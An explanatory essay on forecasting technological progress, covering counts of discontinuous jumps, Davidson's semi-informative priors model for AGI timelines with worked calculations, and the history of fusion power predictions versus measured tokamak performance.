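AI Impacts had investigated eight of the technologies in Sempere's sample and found large, robust jumps in three. Sempere had rated seven of the eight as plausible big jumps and was doubtful about the other. A member of the AI Impacts team pointed out that three out of seven is about 42 percent, so Sempere's guess of one third might be too low. Sempere replied that the overlap was too small to tell. If the true rate were 32 percent, the chance of finding exactly two jumps among eight technologies would be 28 percent, and the chance of exactly three would be 27 percent.

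The AI Impacts researcher's more basic worry was that the samples count different things. "Robotics" covers many technologies, while "condoms" covers one. If a field contains 20 independent trends and each has a 2 percent chance of a jump, the chance of at least one jump somewhere in the field is 33 percent. Broad fields would then seem to jump often even though their parts rarely do. To check, Sempere divided the list into broad and narrow entries and found big jumps in 24 percent of each group, but 50 entries are too few to rule out a difference.

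Printing shows what each method misses. Sempere counted it as a big jump. AI Impacts found that the price of books fell sharply after the printing press, but a similar fall seems to have occurred not long before, when paper replaced parchment. The change in growth rate was clearer, with the doubling time of book production falling from 104 years to 43. Sempere thought that requiring robustness removes real jumps along with doubtful ones whenever the records are poor. That seems right, so progress in the oldest technologies will tend to look smoother in AI Impacts' data than it was.

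### Smooth on a graph and sudden to everyone else

One critic thought the distinction between smooth and abrupt progress was almost useless for judging risks, because someone with enough hindsight and time in the archives can always find a measure that rose smoothly. Even the number of coronavirus cases followed a smooth curve. The critic preferred to ask whether a technology's effects were sudden for other large groups and their decision-making. For example, European ships may have improved gradually, but their effects on the Aztecs were sudden.

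Sempere replied that the sample involved no such smoothing. Radar went through several versions during the Second World War, each a little better than the last, but Sempere still counted it as a big jump because progress was so fast and because German submarines became much less effective once the Allies had it. If some jumps had been explained away, the true share would be higher than 24 percent.

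This is a good defense of the count, but it doesn't answer the critic's main point. Neither sample measures how surprised outsiders were, and much recent AI progress has surprised nearly everyone despite looking smooth on a graph. But the critic's question needs to be more precise before anyone can count the answers, because almost every technology is sudden to somebody. Researchers would have to specify the group and how much warning it needed.

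### Before and after a major advance

Rick Korzekwa, also a researcher at AI Impacts, noticed that major advances tend to have similar histories whether or not they involve a measured jump. *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (2022) begins with the poor quality of first versions, which are poor because inventors trying to make something work at all neglect everything else. The first nonstop flight across the Atlantic ended in a crash landing, the first apparatus for purifying penicillin didn't produce enough to save the first patient, and the first laser produced a spot too faint to photograph for publication.

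Progress often speeds up after a jump. From 1800 to 1945, the intensity of the brightest artificial light doubled about every ten years. After the invention of the laser in 1960, it doubled about every six months for more than 15 years. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace called this a quick observation that needed checking. If it holds, a forecaster who sees a jump should expect fast progress to continue instead of a return to the old trend.

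Major advances also tend to follow less famous ones. For example, engineers built extremely bright argon flashes in the 1940s, well before the laser. Korzekwa concedes that this pattern may only reflect the general acceleration of technology after 1700, since any point on an accelerating curve comes after unusually fast progress.

The last pattern is that experts disagree about what will work until somebody makes it work. Manhattan Project scientists' estimates of the first atomic bomb's power varied widely, and some expected it to fail. Few of the researchers racing to build a laser thought the winning design would work. Opinions about atomic energy were similarly divided in 1933. These cases suggest that disagreement among experts is poor evidence that a technology is far away.

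The atomic bomb is the clearest exception to the rule that first versions work poorly. Its builders had very little nuclear material and needed a usable weapon quickly, so they solved many practical problems before testing anything. Most technologies should take time to go from a first demonstration to any large effect on the world, but a government in a hurry may be able to eliminate that delay.

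Korzekwa offers these as impressions and puts the chance that at least one is mostly wrong at about 50 percent. Most of the examples were originally candidates for AI Impacts' study of jumps. When a commenter objected that computers, guns and cell phones had developed without jumps, Korzekwa largely agreed, but noted that penicillin had turned out not to be a jump either.

### Larger data sets

Researchers have since counted far more cases, but the steps they count are much smaller. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (M'Hamdi and Jeong, 2026) uses distributors' catalogs listing about 1.74 million electronic components to track 29 capabilities, such as the speed of memory chips. It counts a substantial advance whenever the best products improved by more than about 26 percent from one observation to the next. Of 63 episodes of advance, 49 (78 percent) lasted only a year.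 In three-year periods that began with an advance, the first year supplied 79 percent of the improvement on average, compared with 33 percent if growth had been perfectly steady.

Components improve in steps, but a period chosen because it begins with an advance will naturally have a strong first year. The share of one-year episodes is also unremarkable. In a wider sample of 204 capabilities, about 11 percent of yearly observations contained an advance. If advances came at random at that rate, about 89 percent of episodes would last a single year, more than the 78 percent in the smaller sample.

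M'Hamdi and Jeong also tried to predict which capabilities would advance next. They started with four facts about each capability's history, and their forecasts got worse when they added twenty about the products on sale and the companies making them.

*Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (Yin and Wang, 2026) covers 6.8 million attempts at about 6,700 tasks in nine fields, including superconductors, AI and Formula 1 racing. In every field, new records came in bursts separated by long periods without any. The longer a task had gone without a record, the longer the next one tended to take. If each attempt were an independent draw from the same distribution, the nth attempt would set a record with probability 1/n, and a thousand attempts would produce about seven records. The actual number of records grows faster than this model predicts, but more slowly than the number of attempts.

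Yin and Wang explain this by proposing that someone occasionally finds a new approach and others then improve its parts one by one, which produces a burst. This would also explain why jumps and faster progress go together in AI Impacts' data. But their study can't supply a yearly rate of large jumps, because it measures time in attempts and counts every record, however small. About 5.8 million of the attempts come from contests on one data-science website.

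By contrast, *Quantitative identification of technological discontinuities using simulation modeling* (2016) reports that, in the fields earlier researchers had measured, performance improved exponentially over the long run and nobody had demonstrated a statistically reliable jump. This is compatible with the catalogs and the contests, because small jumps can average out to steady growth over several decades. But averaging would not hide a jump as large as the one from nuclear weapons, so the choice of fields must matter too.

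A large dataset can still have selection bias. Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, compiled 120 histories of how technologies spread and found that a single type of curve explains nearly 95 percent of the variation. But the data preparation required a complete S-curve. This excluded technologies that stalled halfway, so the sample can't show how often that happens.

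## Turning past development times into a probability

The counts of jumps cover technologies that already exist, so they can't show when something nobody has built will first work. That is what people usually want to know about AGI or fusion power. One way to estimate it is to look at how long similar technologies took to develop and convert those times into a chance of success for each year of trying. The arithmetic is easy, but deciding which technologies and which years to count is much harder.

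### Laplace and the sunrise

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace posed an extreme version of the problem. Suppose you know nothing about the universe except that the sun has risen every day so far, and you want to estimate the chance that it will rise tomorrow. Dividing the number of sunrises by the number of days gives 100 percent, which is far too confident if you have seen only three sunrises. For a technology that doesn't exist yet, the same division gives zero, however promising the work is.

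Laplace assumed that the event has the same chance of happening on every trial, and that before the first trial all values of that chance between 0 and 1 are equally likely. Bayes' rule then leads to a formula known as the rule of succession. After s successes in n trials, the chance that the next trial succeeds is

(s + 1) ÷ (n + 2).

Using Laplace's rule of succession is the same as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the real observations. After three sunrises in three days, the rule gives a 4/5 chance of a fourth the next day.

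To apply the rule to AGI, we can treat each year of research as a trial. The field of AI conventionally dates from a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, so by the end of 2020 there had been 64 trials and no success. The chance of success in 2021 was then 1/66. The chance of failing in all 16 years from 2021 to 2036 was

65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81,

so the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 was 16/81, or about 20 percent.

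Tom Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), a report for the grant-maker then called Open Philanthropy, starts from this calculation and rejects it. Someone at the Dartmouth workshop using Laplace's rule with one-year trials would have given AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving within a year and a 91 percent chance within ten. These estimates are too high, and they also depend on the length of a trial. The ten-year figure is 83 percent if each trial lasts two years, but 99 percent if each lasts a month. Both problems arise because the rule gives the first trial a 50 percent chance of success, whether it lasts a month or a decade. Ambitious research rarely succeeds in its first year, so the starting probability should be much lower.

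### Starting lower

Davidson kept the imaginary observations but changed their proportions. If there is still one imaginary success but N − 1 imaginary failures, the chance of success in the first year, called the first-trial probability, is 1/N.

After n years of real failures, there is still one success, but among N + n observations. The chance of success in the next year is therefore 1/(N + n), and the chance of failure is (N + n − 1)/(N + n). The chance of failing for m years in a row is

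(N + n − 1)/(N + n) × (N + n)/(N + n + 1) × … × (N + n + m − 2)/(N + n + m − 1).

Each denominator cancels the next numerator, which leaves (N + n − 1)/(N + n + m − 1). Subtracting this from 1 gives the chance of success within the next m years:

m ÷ (N + n + m − 1).

Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2. Davidson's best guess for AGI was a first-trial probability of 1/300, so N is 300. With n = 64 and m = 16, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 16 ÷ 379, or 4.2 percent, about a fifth of the figure from Laplace's rule.

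| First-trial probability | Chance of AGI in the first 100 years of research | Chance of AGI from 2021 to 2036, given none before |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 99% | 20% |
| 1/50 | 67% | 12% |
| 1/100 | 50% | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 25% | 4.2% |
| 1/1,000 | 9% | 1.5% |
| 1/3,000 | 3% | 0.5% |

Long failure to build AGI is strong evidence only against an expectation of quick success, so by itself it gives little support to the common argument that AGI must be far away. If N is 300 and we ignore the 64 years of failure, the formula gives a 16 ÷ 315, or 5.1 percent, chance of success in a 16-year period. Counting the failures lowers it only to 4.2 percent. Under Laplace's rule, which starts by expecting quick success, the same 64 years reduce the chance from 94 percent to 20 percent. Someone who puts the chance at 1 percent must have thought from the beginning that AGI would probably take many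 centuries.

The formula also explains the common rule of thumb that something which has gone on for a number of years will probably go on for about as many more. The chance of success reaches 50 percent when m equals N + n − 1. After 64 years of failure, that is 65 more years with Laplace's N of 2, but 363 more with an N of 300. The rule works only if the wait so far is much longer than anyone had reason to expect at the start. Davidson gives the example of a month-old building, which nobody should expect to stand for just one more month, because we know how long buildings usually last.

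The first-trial probability is easy to confuse with the forecast it produces. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an otherwise helpful guide to the model, gives Davidson's best guess for the first-trial probability as 4 percent, which is roughly his forecast for the whole period to 2036. If 4 percent were the chance for the first year alone, N would be 25 and the forecast would be about 15 percent.

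### How firmly to hold the first guess, and when to start counting

The first-trial probability is one of four inputs to the model. Another is the number of imaginary successes, which Davidson calls virtual successes. It determines how quickly failures lower the estimate. With v virtual successes, the chance for the next year is

1 ÷ (N + n/v).

Suppose the first-trial probability is 1/100 and a century passes without success. The probability for the next year falls to 1/200 with one virtual success, 1/110 with ten, and 1/1,100 with a tenth of one.

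A large number suits a forecaster who has many similar cases that all took about the same time. A small number suits someone who believes the problem is either very easy or extremely hard, so that a few failures nearly rule out that it is easy. Davidson preferred a number between 0.5 and 1. Choosing 0.5 instead of 1 would lower his estimate from 4.2 percent to 3.6 percent.

The forecaster must also decide when the trials began. Davidson mostly used 1956, but also considered 1945, when engineers built the first general-purpose digital computer, and 2000, when a machine with roughly the computing power of a human brain first became affordable to a very rich buyer. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, starting in 1945 gives 4.1 percent and starting in 2000 gives 4.8 percent. Starting in 5000 BC, on the theory that people have always tried to automate their work, gives only 0.2 percent. But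 technology advanced much more slowly in ancient times, so an ancient year should not count as a full trial. If each year counts in proportion to the technological progress made in it, the years from 5000 BC to 1956 amount to about 139 modern ones, and the forecast rises to 3.1 percent.

The remaining input is the definition of a trial, which does not have to be a year. This choice affects the forecast much more than the start date does, but less than the first-trial probability, which can change the forecast more than tenfold.

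### Four classes for one number

Davidson used four reference classes to choose the first-trial probability. He claimed only that he could get some kind of limit or estimate from each, not that they were the best ones for AGI. The last column gives his opinion of how informative each one is.

| Reference class | What it suggests for the first-trial probability | How informative |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3,000; cautious estimate 1/300, optimistic estimate 1/50 | Most |
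| High-impact technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, perhaps below 1/300 | Weakly |
| Developments that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

The class of ambitious but feasible technologies sets a minimum probability. Science has a good record, and Davidson thought it unreasonable to give a serious field less than a 3 percent chance of reaching one of its central aims in a century of sustained effort. A technology counts as feasible if many experts think it will eventually be possible and a fair number think it may be possible within decades. A weakness of this definition is that it depends on expert opinion. For example, atomic energy might not have qualified in 1933, when Rutherford called it "moonshine".

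The technologies people were trying to build in 2020 provide a check on the method. If it gave AGI a high chance, it would have to give similar chances to other ambitious projects, and it would then predict more technological revolutions than anyone expects. Davidson supposed that scientists were working on ten transformative technologies and expected fewer than 0.5 of them to succeed in ten years, which is less than one success per 200 project-years. The first-trial probability can be somewhat higher, because in this model the annual chance falls as failures accumulate.

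Davidson assumed that two developments in history had transformed work and society, and that the chance of another in any year was proportional to that year's technological progress. AGI is only one possible development of this kind, so its annual chance should be lower than the chance of at least one such development. People who dismiss AGI because its effects would be unrealistically large can cite the rarity of such effects as a reason for a low probability, but not for a probability of zero. However, two cases are very few, and Davidson conceded that perhaps no past development has had an impact comparable to AGI's.

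Mathematical conjectures have the best data. AI Impacts collected notable ones without selecting them for difficulty, and found that an unsolved conjecture had about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in the next year. But conjectures are also the least relevant class, as the class with the best records often is, because proving a theorem isn't much like building AGI.

Davidson settled on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100 without using a formula to combine the four figures. His best guess was 1/300, "perhaps higher." He thought a reasonable person could change any of the individual figures by a factor of three.

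In a footnote, Davidson lists other reference classes that his reviewers proposed, including hard business problems and ancient ambitions such as immortality and turning lead into gold. Another was the time from the first idea of a technology to its realization, as with flight from the ancient Greeks to the Wright brothers. He did not work out what estimates these would give, but the ancient ambitions would surely lower his. The choice of reference class therefore remains a problem, although the model at least shows which number depends on it.

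### Eleven successes

*Don't rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*, one of the supplements to Davidson's report, lists the scientific and technical achievements that serve as evidence for the most informative class. For example, chemists went from a disputed definition of an element in 1789 to the periodic table in 1871, and medicine went from folk remedies for infections in 1900 to most of today's classes of antibiotics by 1962. The 11 development times range from 15 years for the atomic bomb to 148 for steam power, with a median of 75 years and a mean of 78.

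Many of these times depend on the chosen start and end dates. The period for flight runs from 1900 to the moon landing and the jumbo jet in 1969. It would last 3 years instead of 69 if it ended with the Wrights' first powered flight, and more than two thousand if it began with the ancient Greeks. Solar power's period is 136 years because it ends when solar panels supplied 2.6 percent of the world's electricity. The list seems to reach 11 entries only by using the history of DNA twice, once up to 1957 and once up to 2020.

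A more serious problem is that every item on the list succeeded. Survivorship bias is the error of studying only successes because the failures left no record or nobody looked for them. It especially distorts estimates of development time, because a list of finished technologies leaves out both the failures and the slow projects that may still succeed. The bias is worse for recent technologies. If work on a technology began in 1990 and was finished by 2026, it took at most 36 years. Slower projects from 1990 are still under way, so they can't appear on the list.

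Davidson divided his estimate by three to allow for this bias. He thought the bias was less severe than it looks because experts consider AGI feasible, and because researchers tend to abandon hopeless projects, so a field that has kept going for decades is more likely to resemble the successes. The point about persistence is fairly weak, since alchemists kept trying to make gold for centuries.

### Why unfinished cases must count

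Statisticians have a better remedy than dividing by a guess. Suppose, to take invented data, that a forecaster knows of six technologies that people finished after 20, 30, 40, 60, 80 and 100 years. Together they took 330 years and produced six successes. If the chance of success is the same in every year, the best estimate of it is

6 ÷ 330 = 1/55.

Now suppose the forecaster looks harder and finds four more technologies that people are still developing, after 75, 75, 100 and 120 years. We don't know how long these will take in the end, but we do know that they have used up another 370 years without success. These years are failed trials just like the 19 years before the quickest technology succeeded. The estimate becomes

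6 ÷ (330 + 370) = 6 ÷ 700, or about 1/117.

Adding four unfinished cases cuts the annual chance by more than half. The chance of success within 16 years falls from about 25 percent to 13 percent.

Including the four unfinished cases but treating their current ages as final development times would also be wrong. It would count all four as successes, giving 10 successes in 700 years, or 1/70. An unfinished case should add its years to the total without adding to the number of successes.

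This calculation works when we stop observing a project for a reason unrelated to its prospects, usually because the record only runs to the present. People tend to abandon projects that look hopeless, so a project that ended after ten years was probably further from success than one that is ten years old and still has funding. Counting only the ten years would make the estimate too optimistic. Projects that left no trace are a bigger problem because the forecaster can't know to count them. If there were also ten forgotten programs that each lasted 30 years, including them in the invented data would give 6 ÷ 1,000, or about 1/167.

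Davidson's 11 successes took 860 years in total, or one success per 78 years. Dividing that rate by three implies another 1,720 years of unsuccessful effort, such as 23 projects that each ran for 75 years. Nobody has listed the projects that have not succeeded, such as fusion power, to check whether that is too many or too few. Arguing about what belongs on that list would be more useful than arguing about the factor of three.

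### Years that count for more than others

A year in which 50,000 people work on a problem should count for more than a year in which 50 do, but the calculation so far counts every year equally. If effort is growing quickly, the next 16 years may contain more attempts than the last 64.

Davidson therefore also defined a trial as a 1 percent increase in the total amount of AI research ever done. He used percentages because research usually has diminishing returns, and because he was unsure even of the order of magnitude of the effort AGI would need. Research in the United States had grown by about 4.3 percent a year since 1930. He wanted this definition to give the same forecast as calendar years if AI research had grown at that rate. But the number of AI papers suggested growth of about 11 percent a year, which would mean about two and a half times as many trials each year.

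The formula shows the effect. The 64 past years now count as about 159 trials and the next 16 years as about 40, so the chance of AGI by 2036 is

40 ÷ (300 + 159 + 40 − 1) = 8 percent.

This is nearly double the earlier 4.2 percent, even though past failures have increased in the same proportion as future attempts. The added failures lower the probability less than the added attempts raise it, because the probability is kept low mostly by the 300, which hasn't changed.

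Davidson's other definition of a trial was a 1 percent increase in the most computing power anyone had used to develop a single AI system. That amount had been growing very fast because chips were getting cheaper and companies were spending more. The largest system in 2020, OpenAI's language model GPT-3, had used about $4.6 million worth of computing. For the largest system of 2036, Davidson considered spending of $100 million and $100 billion. Using his central estimate of how much computing contributes compared with research, he put the chance of AGI by 2036 at 7 percent with the lower spending and 13 percent with the higher.

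He also tried estimates based on biology. One assumed a 50 percent chance of AGI by the time developers used as much computing as a human brain performs in 30 years. Another used a far larger amount, the computing done by the nervous systems of all our ancestors. Averaging these with the other approaches gave 15 percent. The biological figures are highly speculative, and they rely on knowledge about how AI works that he had meant to exclude. A more reliable lesson is that forecasts from past development times have to account for whether people are now trying harder than they used to. This can lower a forecast as easily as raise it, because if funding for a technology disappears, few trials take place however many years go by.

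### How 4 percent became 8

Davidson gave some weight to each definition of a trial and some to the possibility that AGI can never exist. He then adjusted the weights because AGI had not arrived by 2020.

An example with a button and a hidden coin toss shows why the weights must change. Each press of the button has an 80 percent chance of making a sound if the coin landed heads, and a 1 percent chance if it landed tails. You press it once and hear nothing. Silence was 20 percent likely with heads and 99 percent likely with tails, so the chance of heads falls from 50 percent to about 17 percent. In the same way, versions of the model that gave AGI a high chance of arriving by 2020 lose weight when it doesn't arrive by then.

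| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability, per year | 1/1,000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Weight on calendar years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Weight on amount of research | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Weight on computing power | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of AGI by 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| Chance of AGI by 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

The high estimate also mostly starts counting around 2000 or later, which leaves out decades of failure. Davidson acknowledged setting the weights by intuition. The range from 1 to 18 percent therefore shows how much the estimate changes when one person varies the inputs within limits they find reasonable. Someone using other reference classes could get an estimate outside that range.

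### What people expected by late 2026

The 8 percent estimate is now dated. By late 2026, many people close to the technology expected AGI much sooner. Demis Hassabis expected it within two to three years, according to *‘It's Soon’* (The Free Press Journal, October 2026). Shane Legg, another founder of DeepMind, gave "Minimal AGI", Legg's own term, a 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028, as Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives ‘Minimal AGI’ before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026). Others expected a longer wait. In Dwarkesh Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. These forecasts don't all concern the same event, and Hassabis and Legg help run a company that is trying to build AGI. Still, even Erdil's date is much earlier than Davidson's central estimate would suggest, since that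 estimate left an 80 percent chance that AGI would not arrive before 2100.

The estimate from the calendar-year formula, by contrast, has fallen. By the end of 2026 there will have been 70 years without AGI, with 10 left until the end of 2036, so the chance of AGI in those 10 years is 10 ÷ 379, or 2.6 percent. Each further year without AGI lowers this figure, whatever else happens in AI research.

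Davidson deliberately asked what someone should believe if they had been isolated since 1956 and had heard only how much effort was going into AI and whether AGI existed yet. He left evidence about what AI systems could do for a later step. In 2021 he thought this evidence would lower the chances for the next few years, because the systems of the time were nowhere near AGI. If it ruled out AGI before the end of 2025, his 8 percent estimate would fall to 4.6 percent.

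By late 2026, the evidence left out of the 2.6 percent estimate pointed to a higher probability. To raise the estimate to 50 percent, that evidence would have to be about 37 times as likely in a world where AGI arrives by 2036 as in one where it doesn't. One impressive demonstration would probably not be strong enough evidence, but several years of rapid progress across many kinds of work could be. The reference class gives a starting estimate, which in this case now matters much less than what has happened since.

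### Conjectures after AI

The figure of 1 in 170 for mathematical conjectures has become dated in a different way, because it comes from a time when human mathematicians did all or nearly all of the work. In November 2026, a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. In six papers dated December 4, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology, as GeekRadar reported in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (December 2026). By then, about half of new mathematics papers disclosed contributions from AI, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (November 2026).

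The old rate accurately described the past, but a forecast for the late 2020s based on it would have been too low. At 1 in 170 a year, an open conjecture has about a 6 percent chance of being solved within ten years. If AI made solutions ten times as frequent, the chance would be about 45 percent. More data on human mathematicians would not have improved the forecast, because the rate changed when AI began to do the work.

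The factor of ten is invented. We can't estimate the real one from the famous solutions because, like the airplane and the atomic bomb, they are successes that everyone has heard of. To estimate the new rate, someone would have to take a list of conjectures drawn up before AI could solve them, such as the one AI Impacts used, and count both those solved since and those still open, treating the open ones as unfinished cases.

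The same problem affects the other classes if AI speeds up research in general. Twentieth-century development times would then be too long for technologies that AI helps to develop, though perhaps not by much where the slow part is building and testing machines. A forecaster can shorten the expected time, but has to base the size of the adjustment on evidence about AI, because the historical record doesn't show how much AI speeds up research.

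### Is research a series of trials?

Treating research as repeated trials means that each year is like a roll of the same die, but real research accumulates. The model gives 1957 a better chance of producing AGI than any later year, even though nobody could have built it then, because people first had to invent much of modern computing. A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* was willing to accept trials as a simplification, but thought it senseless to speak of a clear "first trial" whose probability had any bearing on the rest. The commenter considered the result useless, not even "semi-informative".

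Davidson had expected the objection and offered three replies. One is that a forecaster can start counting later, once enough groundwork exists for success to be possible. This helps a little, although the chance of success would rise gradually instead of jumping from zero on some date.

His more substantial reply was to build models in which AGI requires several separate achievements. In these models the chance of AGI starts near zero, rises for a few decades and then slowly falls. Davidson set them to give the same 25 percent chance of AGI in the first 100 years as the simple model. The chance of AGI by 2036 was then 5.4 percent with two required achievements and 6.9 percent with a hundred, compared with 4.2 percent in the simple model. The figures are higher because these models shift probability from the 1950s and 1960s to later decades.

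He also argued that the inputs matter more than the shape of the curve. Anyone who shares his view of how hard AGI looked at the start, how much to learn from failure and how fast effort is growing should get an answer within a factor of two of his, whatever model they use. He admitted that the argument was not conclusive. It seems right for a period that starts 64 years into the work, and it resolves the complaint about 1957, but not the commenter's doubt that a first-trial probability means anything. The best response to that doubt is to restate 1/300 as a 25 percent chance of success in the first century, which people can at least compare with the record of other fields.

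The replies depend on not knowing how many achievements are still missing. In the models with several achievements, Davidson assumed only that at least one was missing in 2020, so there might have been just one. Knowledge of the remaining steps can matter more than any number of past cases, because the forecast can drop sharply if we know that more than one achievement is missing. With Laplace's optimistic rule for each achievement, the chance of finishing by 2036 is 20 percent if one is missing, 4 percent if two are and 0.8 percent if three are. These figures are too pessimistic because the calculation treats the achievements as unrelated, so even 997 earlier successes would not raise the estimate for the last three.

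Davidson therefore recommended the method only for projects whose difficulty is deeply uncertain. It would be silly to use it for the next iPhone after Apple has announced the release date, or for the number of transistors on a chip, which rose steadily enough to extrapolate. The method also gives a poor answer when a forecaster is confident of a latest possible date, because the model always leaves a long tail of later dates. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the model still gives a 20 percent chance of failure after 1,200 years of trying.

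## The record of fusion power and its predicted dates

Physicists have been trying to build a fusion power station since about 1950, and none exists yet. Fusion is therefore an unfinished case, the kind missing from Davidson's list of 11 successes. The performance of fusion machines has followed a very different course from the predicted dates. People usually sum up fusion's history with the joke that it is always thirty years away, but this describes only the predictions.

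### What a fusion plant needs

Fusion joins light atomic nuclei into heavier ones and releases energy, as happens in the sun. The easiest fuel to fuse is a mixture of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Their nuclei repel each other and fuse only when they collide at very high speed, so the fuel has to reach 100 million degrees or more. At such temperatures it is a plasma, a gas whose electrons have separated from the nuclei. The most common machine is the tokamak, a ring-shaped chamber in which magnetic fields hold the plasma away from the walls. The main alternative is to crush a tiny capsule of fuel with lasers so that it fuses before it flies apart.

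Whether the fuel gives back more energy than it takes depends on its density n, its temperature T and the energy confinement time τ, which is roughly how long the plasma would take to cool if the heating stopped. Multiplying them gives the triple product. Any nucleus can fuse with any other, so fusion power grows with n², and in the useful range of temperatures it also grows roughly with T². The plasma contains heat in proportion to nT and loses it over the time τ. Fusion power divided by heat loss is therefore proportional to

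n²T² ÷ (nT/τ) = nTτ.

Designers can trade density against confinement time. ITER, an international tokamak under construction in France, should hold 10²⁰ nuclei per cubic meter with a confinement time of 3.7 seconds. SPARC, a much smaller tokamak that the American company Commonwealth Fusion Systems is building, should have four times the density and a confinement time of 0.77 seconds. Wurzel and Hsu (2025) warn in *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* that a high triple product does not make up for a low temperature. In 2018 an experiment at Sandia National Laboratories reached a triple product that would be about enough for a tokamak to break even at 230 million degrees, but Sandia's fuel was at only 30 million degrees.

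Breaking even can also mean several things, because gain is the energy that comes out divided by the energy that goes in, and there are different ways to count the energy going in. In 2021 the OMEGA laser in Rochester, New York, produced more fusion energy than the hot center of its fuel contained, but only 2 or 3 percent of the energy in the laser light. When people say that fusion has passed breakeven, they normally mean scientific gain, which counts all the laser light or heating that enters the chamber as energy going in.

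A power plant has to do much better, because it must also make up for the losses in its own equipment. Suppose a plant's lasers turn 10 percent of their electricity into light, and its turbines turn 40 percent of the heat into electricity. The fuel then needs a gain of

1 ÷ (0.1 × 0.4) = 25

just to keep the lasers running, and the plant still has nothing to sell.

Producing affordable electricity is harder still. The plant has to run for months at a time, breed its own tritium (which barely exists in nature), withstand years of neutron bombardment, and compete with gas and solar power. *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2021) describes the conditions for energy gain as only one of many equally important factors in whether a design becomes a commercial power source.

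### Two decades away

In August 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha, presiding over a United Nations conference in Geneva on the peaceful uses of atomic energy, predicted that someone would find a method of releasing fusion energy in a controlled way "within the next two decades." How far off he was depends on which event counts as fulfilling the prediction. The Joint European Torus (JET), a tokamak in England, released 1.7 megawatts of fusion power in 1991, 16 years after his deadline. The first experiment with a scientific gain above 1 came in 2022, 47 years after the deadline. If he meant a power station, the prediction still hasn't been fulfilled.

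The next famous forecast came from John Cockcroft, who ran Britain's atomic research center at Harwell. In January 1958 Harwell announced that ZETA, its ring-shaped fusion machine, was producing neutrons. Cockcroft told reporters he was 90 percent certain that they came from fusion in a hot plasma, and he predicted practical fusion power in about twenty years. By May his scientists had found that the neutrons came instead from a few nuclei accelerated by instabilities in the plasma. The other nuclei were far too cool to fuse in useful numbers.

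By Wurzel and Hsu's figures, ZETA's plasma was at about a million degrees, and its triple product was about a millionth of what a tokamak needs to break even. So Cockcroft was predicting a power station from a machine whose triple product still had to rise about a millionfold, and no one then knew how plasma would behave as it rose.

Plasmas kept leaking heat much faster than theorists had hoped, and confidence fell during the 1960s. In a 1968 study for Oak Ridge National Laboratory, David Rose, a nuclear engineer at MIT, assumed that physicists would learn to confine a plasma and considered whether engineers could then build the rest of the plant. This separated two problems that the twenty-year forecasts had combined.

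### Dates that depended on money

In 1976 the US Energy Research and Development Administration published a plan for magnetic fusion that gave different start dates for a demonstration plant, depending on how much the government spent.

| Level of effort | Demonstration plant running by |
|---|---|
| Maximum effective | 1990 |
| Accelerated | 1993 |
| Aggressive | 1998 |
| Moderate | 2005 |
| Flat budget | perhaps never |

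In 2012 dollars, annual spending would have peaked at very roughly $4 billion in the moderate version and $9 billion in the fastest one, compared with about $1 billion a year for the flat budget. Actual spending on magnetic fusion peaked in 1984 at about $470 million, or roughly $1 billion in 2012 dollars. By 1997 it had fallen to about $230 million, well below the flat budget after inflation. Congress had passed a law in 1980 that set a goal of having a demonstration plant at the turn of the century, but it never provided the money.

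The dates in the 1976 plan depended on funding that the government never provided, so it is unfair to cite the plan as another failed prediction, as people often do. Only its forecast for a flat budget was tested, and that forecast has been right so far. The plan's supporters can't claim the other dates as good forecasts either, because those dates remain untested.

Later forecasts usually didn't give different dates for different budgets. *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?* (Takeda, Keeley and Managi, 2023) collects many of them. A 2005 history of the American program gives 2025 as the target for a demonstration plant. A 2012 European roadmap set a goal of fusion electricity by 2050, and by 2019 Europe expected its demonstration plant to start in the 2050s. Britain plans to finish STEP, its prototype power plant, by 2040.

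### What the machines achieved

The measurements improved enormously while the predicted dates for fusion power moved later. The table uses Wurzel and Hsu's data for ZETA and for tokamaks that came after it. The last column compares each triple product with the one ITER's designers expect.

| Machine | Year | Triple product, compared with ZETA | Share of ITER's expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZETA, Britain | 1957 | 1 | 0.00001% |
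| T-3, Soviet Union | 1969 | 22 times | 0.0003% |
| Princeton Large Torus, US | 1976 | 3,600 times | 0.04% |
| Alcator C, US | 1984 | 130,000 times | 1.6% |
| JET, Britain | 1991 | 680,000 times | 8% |
| TFTR, US | 1995 | 880,000 times | 11% |

From T-3 to TFTR, the best triple product in a tokamak doubled about every 1.7 years, faster than the number of transistors on a chip, which doubled about every two years. No tokamak has beaten TFTR's figure in the 31 years since. Someone who extrapolated the trend in 1995 would have expected a machine to reach ITER's level around 2000, but ITER is now scheduled to reach it in 2039.

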